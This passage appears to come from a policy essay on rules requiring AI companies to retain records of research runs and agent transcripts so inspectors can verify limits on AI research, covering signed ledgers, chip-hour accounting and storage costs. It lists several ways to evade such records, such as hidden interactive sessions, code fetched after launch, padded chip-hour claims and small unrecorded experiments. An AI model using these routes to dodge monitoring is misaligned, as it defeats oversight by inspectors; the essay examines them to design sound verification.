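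Some consequential work needs no AI chips. The researcher in the earlier example, who discovered that test questions had leaked into the training data, used model scores from recorded runs, but she could have made the chart on a laptop. If an agent had done the analysis, the rule would cover its transcript because the agent would have read the results of a run. I can't find a comparable way to cover a person working on a laptop, short of monitoring everything they do on it.

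### Recording without anyone's help

On a shared cluster, software decides which jobs get chips, so a company can refuse chips to any job that has no record. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *LoopTitan*. They wanted to know whether a language model improves when data passes through some of its layers twice. AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, following plans that the researchers wrote or approved.

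LoopTitan's software creates a record of each run before the run queues for chips, and nobody can change the recorded code version, settings or data hashes afterwards. The published records cover 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 that failed or were stopped. The rules also forbid repeating a run because its result looks wrong, which stops people from quietly replacing a disappointing result.

LoopTitan shows that thorough records are practical for a team that wants them. A researcher could still evade them by trying many ideas by hand in one interactive session, which might produce a single record, or by launching a harmless-looking program that downloads its real code after it starts. The company could respond by allowing interactive work only through a notebook service that logs each command, and by saving the code that each program loads. These measures would deal with carelessness and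 most individual evasion, but they would not stop a company that wanted to deceive inspectors, because its own administrators would control the recording software.

A record made at launch is not enough for a long run, because the settings may change later. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how Marin, an open project to build language models, starts a large run with a solid recipe and adapts it "mid-flight when necessary". If the run is restarted to make a change, the restart would trigger a new record automatically. Otherwise, the training program would have to report the new value.

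Agents are easier to record than people because the server that runs the model can log every prompt and reply, whatever the agent does. If a company uses its own model, it controls that server.

### Keeping the records intact

A company that stores its own records could rewrite an awkward one before handing it to an inspector. A signed ledger can expose the change without showing the inspector any records in advance. Scher suggests such a ledger for an AI company's code and refers to a scheme for nuclear weapons by Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*.

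They designed it so that North Korea could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets. Applied to a company that makes 10,000 run records a day, it would work like this:

1. Each night, the company adds a random number to every record and hashes the result. Without the random number, someone could guess common settings, hash the guesses and look for a match.
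2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, and continues until only one hash, called the root, is left.
3. It signs the root together with the previous night's, and sends it to the inspector. The root is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the records.
4. Months later, the inspector asks for one record. The company supplies it with its random number and the 14 other hashes she needs to recalculate the root. If anyone has changed a single character of the record, her answer will not match.

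Because each root also covers the one before, the company cannot replace an old night's records without breaking every later link.

The ledger proves that a record has not changed since the night of the commitment. The company could still have written a false record that afternoon, left one out, or deleted the file later. An encrypted second copy held by an outside body would protect against deletion.

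Philippe and colleagues partly addressed omissions by dividing a map of North Korea into 151,200 points and giving each one an entry in the ledger, though they expected only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected a particular place, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing any others. A ledger of computing could similarly have an entry for each chip in each hour, recording which run used the chip or that it was idle. The inspector could choose entries at random. She would still need an independent way to tell whether a chip marked idle had really been idle, just as the nuclear scheme relies on inspections to establish that the list is complete.

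### Finding hours that nobody recorded

Inspectors can look for missing records by comparing the hours that the chips were available with the hours covered by the run records. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (10,000 × 24 × 30). If the records cover 7.0 million, only 2.8% is missing, but those 200,000 chip-hours could contain 10,000 experiments of 20 chip-hours each. At the speed assumed earlier, they would be enough to repeat all the research in the transformer paper about 7,200 times.

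Most of the missing time will usually have an innocent explanation, such as repairs or chips waiting for work. Power readings can help, because a busy chip uses much more electricity than an idle one. But if they showed that the chips were idle for 190,000 of the 200,000 missing hours, the remaining 10,000 could still be enough for 500 hidden experiments. The company could also make the totals match by padding its records, for example by claiming that a run took 1,000,000 chip-hours when it took 900,000 and using the other 100,000 for something else.

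LoopTitan does a simpler version of this accounting. Before each launch, it adds up the chip-hours already used, including those of failed runs. If the new run would exceed the budget, a researcher decides whether to launch it. One study used 315 of its 640 budgeted chip-hours. The total comes from the run records, so it omits any use of the chips outside the system.

To catch padding and unrecorded runs, an inspector needs evidence from the chips themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that software built into each chip should occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. The company would keep the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and work with the company to check that repeating the recorded training would produce the saved copies.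 A copy that matched no record would point to an unrecorded run. Repeating part of a run could also show whether it needed the hours claimed.

The method works much better against a large amount of hidden work than against one small experiment. Using 200,000 chip-hours in a month would take at least 278 of the 10,000 chips, even if they ran all month, so a random sample of 100 chips would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. If someone instead hid one experiment that used eight chips for two and a half hours, and each chip saved a copy once a day, the same sample would have less than a 1% chance of catching it. Shavit says that the system does not cover small-scale training, and that many chips already sold lack the security features it requires.

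Later work has not removed these limits. Scher's 2026 survey mentions methods by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) for verifying that a developer used particular data to train a particular model, but describes them as not yet ready for use. It also suggests that software could classify what chips are doing from signs such as power draw and memory use. This might distinguish training from answering users' questions, but distinguishing a new training method from an old one would be much harder.

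All of this accounting starts from a list of the company's chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any agreement to restrict research, and knows of no method that reliably finds every cluster of eight H100s. A company could rent that many under another name.

### Reading the records

An inspector who receives 100,000 genuine records may still not know what the research was about. One model is "M4" in LoopTitan's records, "Unrolled" in its published version, and the "non-revisit control" in the paper. The discussions that explain the decisions are in Chinese. Tian and colleagues provide a table matching the names, but a company's researchers would have no reason to make one unless the rule required it.

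Software can do part of the interpretation. LoopTitan has a checker that compares each run's recorded settings with the approved plan and reports any undeclared difference. It doesn't use the agent's own description of the run. However, the checker only works if there is a written plan, and most quick experiments don't have one.

Another AI system can sometimes do more with retained records. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a coding agent chose and carried out five studies in a row. It kept append-only records of its plans, the evidence for each claim, and every request to an outside model with the reply. A reviewing agent from a different model family then re-ran each study from these records. It could recompute the results of every first draft, and found problems with their interpretation. Fujimura cites work by Luo and colleagues showing that logs and code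 reveal mistakes such as data leakage and selective reporting far better than the final paper.

Those results are encouraging for inspectors, but the agent had instructions to prepare its records for a reviewer, and each study ran on a laptop. A company's automatic run records would not include a list of claims to check, and many of the experiments would be too expensive to repeat.

Marin's records are a better example of what a person needs to read. The project began at Stanford in 2024 and now develops its models mainly through the nonprofit Open Athena, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Marin says it records all its experiments as public GitHub issues. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* lists many of them with links to run data and a one-line conclusion. The conclusion for tests of adding reformatted Wikipedia and Stack Exchange pages was "No major improvement compared to control."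 For a method of keeping training stable, it was "seems not harmful. We'll use it."

That second conclusion is useful because it gives both the decision and the rather weak reason for it, which settings and scores alone would not. However, the list is hand-picked, and some entries have no conclusion. An inspector should start with such a list and use the underlying issues and run records to find what it leaves out.

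A retention rule could require one sentence on each run's purpose and another on what the team concluded. People would often fill these in badly. When agents do the work, the transcript would usually contain both, although an agent's explanation can be wrong, as in Wong's batch-size example.

### How much storage the rule needs

The cost depends almost entirely on whether the company keeps the models it trains. The estimate below uses illustrative figures. It assumes that the company with 10,000 chips makes 100,000 runs a month and keeps everything for five years, and that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. An agent produces roughly 5 megabytes of text per working day. Small models average a billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The company also trains one large model with a trillion parameters, and a checkpoint from which training can resume takes 16 bytes per parameter.

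| What the company keeps | Size | Added each month | Monthly cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and hashes | 0.1 MB per run | 0.01 TB | $12 |
| Patches and untracked code | 1 MB per run | 0.1 TB | $120 |
| Program output | 20 MB per run | 2 TB | $2,400 |
| Agent transcripts | 5 MB for each of 50,000 agent working days | 0.25 TB | $300 |
| Final weights of small models | 2 GB per run | 200 TB | $240,000 |
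| Large model, one checkpoint a day | 16 TB each | 480 TB | $576,000 |
| Large model, one checkpoint an hour | 16 TB each | 11,520 TB | $13.8 million |

At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost $14.4 million a month. The first four items add up to less than $3,000, or about 0.02% of the chip cost. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, a company could hardly object to the cost of storing text. But keeping every hourly checkpoint would cost almost as much as the chips. The table also leaves out datasets, which could add a great deal to the total.

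The company may not need to keep the weights of small models if it can train them again. In one test, Tian and colleagues stopped a run after four steps and resumed it for four more, and every value in the model exactly matched an uninterrupted run of eight steps. But that was a short test on the same system, and software that runs today may not run in five years. A reasonable compromise would be to keep text for the full period, small models for a few months, and a few checkpoints from each large run.

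### Privacy, trade secrets and the burden on researchers

Cost is therefore a weaker objection to the rule than surveillance. A company would keep five years of its researchers' commands, mistakes and half-formed ideas. A manager could use these records to judge performance, and a government could use them to look for disloyal staff. Scher warns that tools for verifying research restrictions could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The law would have to limit who may read the records and for what purpose.

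Agents' transcripts raise fewer of these concerns, except where they quote people. But the company's researchers and customers may use the same chips and models. The rule should exclude customers' conversations, for the reasons raised in the ChatGPT case. A researcher could then hide an experiment by talking to the model through an ordinary customer account. The company could forbid this, but inspectors could check compliance only by examining the conversations that the exclusion protects.

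The company's strongest objection is that a retention rule would put its trade secrets at greater risk. Complete run records would show how to train its best models and which approaches to avoid, so a thief could save months of work by stealing them. Much of this information already exists in scattered places, but collecting and indexing it would make theft more rewarding.

Philippe and colleagues' scheme also helps because it lets a company reveal its declaration in layers. For each run, the company could first disclose the date, the number of chips, the duration, and whether a person or an agent launched it. It would disclose the code and settings later, and only for runs the inspector had reason to ask about. Such a system could give an inspector a rough measure of the amount of research that agents do without revealing any training method. An automated reviewer of the kind Scher proposes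 could examine the code and settings on the company's premises.

The rule could add little daily work for researchers, since software would create the records. On 3 November 2026, Tian and colleagues published the plan for one study at 10:28 and had launched and checked all eight of its runs by 13:42, even though their system requires much more than the proposed rule, including approved plans and budgets. I worry more that a researcher who knows inspectors may read about every failed idea might try fewer strange ones, or try them on her own laptop.

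### A rule for large runs only

A narrower rule would require records only for runs above a certain size, say 1,000 chip-hours, which is about 1.4 × 10^21 operations on H100s running at 40% of full speed. This would collect far fewer details about individual researchers but still cover most of the computing, since a few percent of jobs used most of the chip time in the two clusters described earlier. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, researchers would eventually need runs of this size to show that many important ideas are worthwhile.

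The threshold would exclude all 10,000 hidden experiments in the earlier example. It would also have excluded LoopTitan's main comparison, in which no run took more than 8 × 10^19 operations. In that comparison, reusing layers gained almost nothing, and knowing this could save another team from building a large model that way. A company could also stay under the threshold by splitting a long run into shorter ones, so the rule would have to add together runs that continue the same model.

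| Unrecorded work | Rule for every run on AI chips | Rule for runs above 1,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks and scratch scripts | Caught when they use AI chips; a laptop analysis escapes unless an agent did it | Almost all escape |
| Settings changed at launch | Caught, if the recorder also copies prompts and other inputs from outside the code | Caught for the largest runs, including most of those behind released models |
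| Experiments in agents' sandboxes | Caught when they use AI chips, along with the agent's transcript | Nearly all escape; each autoresearch experiment lasts five minutes |
| Work in code systems other than git | Caught if it runs on AI chips, because the record includes a readable copy of the code | Caught only for large runs |

The narrower rule would give an inspector most of the records useful for learning how a company trained its released models. It would be a poor choice for finding out whether people or agents did the research, because agents can do hundreds of small experiments for each large run.

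A company could keep text records for every run, and save checkpoints and copies of data only for runs above the threshold. By the estimate above, the text for all 100,000 runs costs very little, so dropping the small runs would save hardly any money. The argument for a threshold depends instead on privacy and trade secrets, and disclosing records in layers would address part of that concern while keeping the records of small experiments.
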